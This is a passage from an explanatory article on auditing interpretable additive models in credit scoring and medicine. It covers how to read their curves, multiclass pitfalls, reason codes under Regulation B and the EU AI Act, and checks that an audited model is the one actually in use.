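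Several of the researchers had developed the EBM software, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. But their participants were not professional auditors, and an auditor with more time and a checklist might do better. The checklist could require an explanation for every spike, dip and jump, making it harder to accept these features without investigating them.

### Separate curves instead of heat maps

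Interactions may be easier to read as several curves for one feature than as a heat map. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a model that uses such curves. For bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m. the contribution is +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off.

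In a study, 25 people correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour when using these curves, and 34% when using a GA2M's curve and heat maps. The 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert answered 65% and 31% correctly. The researchers did not balance the order of the two tests or the datasets, so practice or an easier dataset could explain part of the gap.

In the bicycle model, the curve for the hour does not show the hour's full effect. Temperature and year each have different curves before and after about 6:30 a.m., so moving the hour past 6:30 adds a further 36 to 334 rentals. The plot has a dotted line to warn readers of this. This type of model was also less accurate than an EBM with pairwise terms on 11 of 24 datasets and more accurate on only one.

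### When a curve rises but the probability falls

A model that chooses between three or more outcomes, or classes, has a separate curve for each one. It calculates a score for each class, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. So a class's probability can fall even as its curve rises, if another class's curve rises faster.

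Suppose a model considers three diagnoses equally likely for a 50-year-old. For an 80-year-old who is otherwise the same, the age curves change the scores as follows:

| Diagnosis | Change in score | Probability at 50 | Probability at 80 | Change minus the average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +1 | 33% | 11% | −0.33 |
| Pneumonia | +3 | 33% | 84% | +1.67 |
| Cold | 0 | 33% | 4% | −1.33 |

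The flu curve rises even though the probability of flu falls by two-thirds. Only the differences between the scores matter, so adding the same function of age to all three curves changes none of the probabilities. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with six versions of one small model. All the curves rise in one version and fall in another, yet the predictions are identical.

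Subtracting the average change, as in the last column, gives the right directions here but can fail when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 98% of patients survive, 1% die of cause B and 1% die of cause C. If a change in a feature raises the score for B by 1 and the score for C by 3 but leaves the score for survival the same, the probability of B rises from 1% to 2.3%. The average change across the three classes is 1.33, so subtracting it would make the curve for B fall.

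Zhang, Tan and colleagues correct for this by choosing a different shift at each point, so that no class's curve moves in the opposite direction to its average predicted probability. Among the shifts that allow this, their method picks the one that leaves the curves smoothest, which is the one closest to subtracting the average. In the example, it subtracts 1, so the curve for survival falls by 1, B's stays flat and C's rises by 2. B's curve no longer moves in the wrong direction, but it still doesn't show that the probability of B more than doubled. An auditor who cares about one particular outcome should also calculate its probability for a range of real cases.

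The researchers applied the correction to data on all live births in the United States in 2011, with 12 classes: survival, ten causes of death, and all other causes. In the usual plots, which show each cause relative to survival, all 11 death curves fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the causes did not differ more. They did differ in the corrected plots, where the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in accidents and the risk of death from congenital malformations peaked at a birth weight of about 1,500 grams.

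### How long does it take to check a large model?

The plots of a large model are as exact as those of a small one, but reviewers have more of them to read. Hegselmann and colleagues trained a model with 714 features, which had an AUC of 0.872. To make the model reviewable, they cut it to 34 features and 34 heat maps, which lowered the AUC to 0.850. Almost all of this loss came from removing features; reducing the heat maps from 561 to 34 lowered the AUC by only 0.002.

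At two minutes per plot, the smaller model's 68 plots would take over two hours to read. The larger model's 714 curves would take 24 hours, and its roughly 250,000 possible heat maps would take more than four years of full-time work. Overlapping features add to the effort. The intensive-care model included both a patient's total score on a coma scale and the component scores, so a reader had to consider several curves together to see the effect of being in a coma.

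Simpler shapes can also save time. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest dividing each feature into fewer intervals than the 256 they used. Koike restricts every pairwise term to a single smooth hill or dip, and reports accuracy comparable to that of standard GAMs on six datasets and close to that of GA2Ms.

### Reasons for a single decision

Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM to predict FICO scores, a widely used US measure of creditworthiness, and explained its predictions for two applicants. For each applicant, they ranked the features by the size of their contributions.

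The high-scoring applicant's largest contributions came from an average credit history of 235 months and from using 0% of the available credit. The low-scoring applicant's came from having 57 credit agreements and still owing 68% of the original amount on instalment loans. These reasons explain the NAM's prediction exactly, but not FICO's own formula, which is secret.

The ranking also depends on how the dataset splits a person's history into features. The low-scoring applicant had 11 accounts with payments at least 60 days late, yet late payment was not among the top two reasons. Several features cover late payment, including the number of late accounts, the share of accounts never late and the time since the last late payment. Each may contribute only modestly even if together they outweigh the others, so it can help to add up the contributions of related features before ranking them.

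A contribution also needs a baseline. With centred curves, the baseline is the average applicant in the training data, but there are other reasonable choices. The following hypothetical applicant has three contributions below zero. The last three columns show how far each one falls short of a different baseline:

| Feature | Contribution | Below the average applicant | Below applicants who barely passed | Below the curve's highest point |
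|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | −20 | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Instalment debt | −15 | 15 | 25 | 27 |
| Recent credit applications | −8 | 8 | 8 | 38 |

The main reason for rejection is credit history under the first baseline, debt under the second and recent applications under the third. All three rankings follow exactly from the same curves, so the lender has to say which baseline it used.

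### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. Telling them only that they missed the minimum score is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

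The commentary accepts either the average for all applicants or the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark as a baseline. It also allows other methods if their results are substantially similar. In the example above, comparing the applicant with each curve's highest point would probably not qualify, because it puts a different reason first.

A GAM makes these calculations easy. If the model has pairwise terms, the lender must decide how to divide each one between its two features. Because equally accurate models can have different curves, two lenders could truthfully give the same applicant different reasons.

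The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Its requirements go well beyond giving reasons:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organizations using it to interpret its output. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.
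- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.
- Articles 10 and 12 cover the origin and preparation of the data, possible biases in them, and automatic logs of the system's operation.
- Article 14 requires human oversight, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

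The plots help with the first two. But a set of log-odds curves is probably not a clear explanation for an applicant, since few data scientists could explain the vertical axis. Article 86 also covers the system's role in the decision, which includes what the staff did with the score.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. The new date for uses such as credit scoring would be December 2027 at the latest, so auditors need to check which dates are in force.

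### What does an audit need besides the plots?

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a NAM may be only a first step towards a trustworthy system. An auditor would need at least the following:

| Question | What the plots provide | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a given value add to the score? | The exact amount | The meaning and units of each feature |
| Where did the data come from? | Occasional clues, such as a spike at an average | Records of how people collected, selected and cleaned the data |
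| How often is the model wrong about each group? | Nothing | Outcomes and group membership for new cases |
| How does a score become a decision? | Nothing | The cut-off, other rules, and records of staff overriding the model |
| Is this the model in use? | Nothing | The deployed software and logs of its inputs and outputs |

Error rates can differ between groups even if the model has no curve for group membership, because the other features may predict outcomes better for one group than another. Measuring the difference requires data on group membership, which a lender may not have. Regulation B generally forbids US lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending. This also makes it hard for lenders to follow Caruana's advice to include a sensitive feature in training and delete its curve only afterward.

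An auditor can check that the plotted model is the one in use by recalculating a random sample of logged scores from the curves and heat maps and comparing the results. If 300 scores all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that a different model produced fewer than about 1% of the logged scores. This works only if the log is complete and unaltered. A digital fingerprint of the model file can show that it has not changed since the audit, but not that the lender is using it. For some decisions, the auditor should also start from the applicant's original documents, because recalculating from the logged inputs would repeat any error made in preparing the data.
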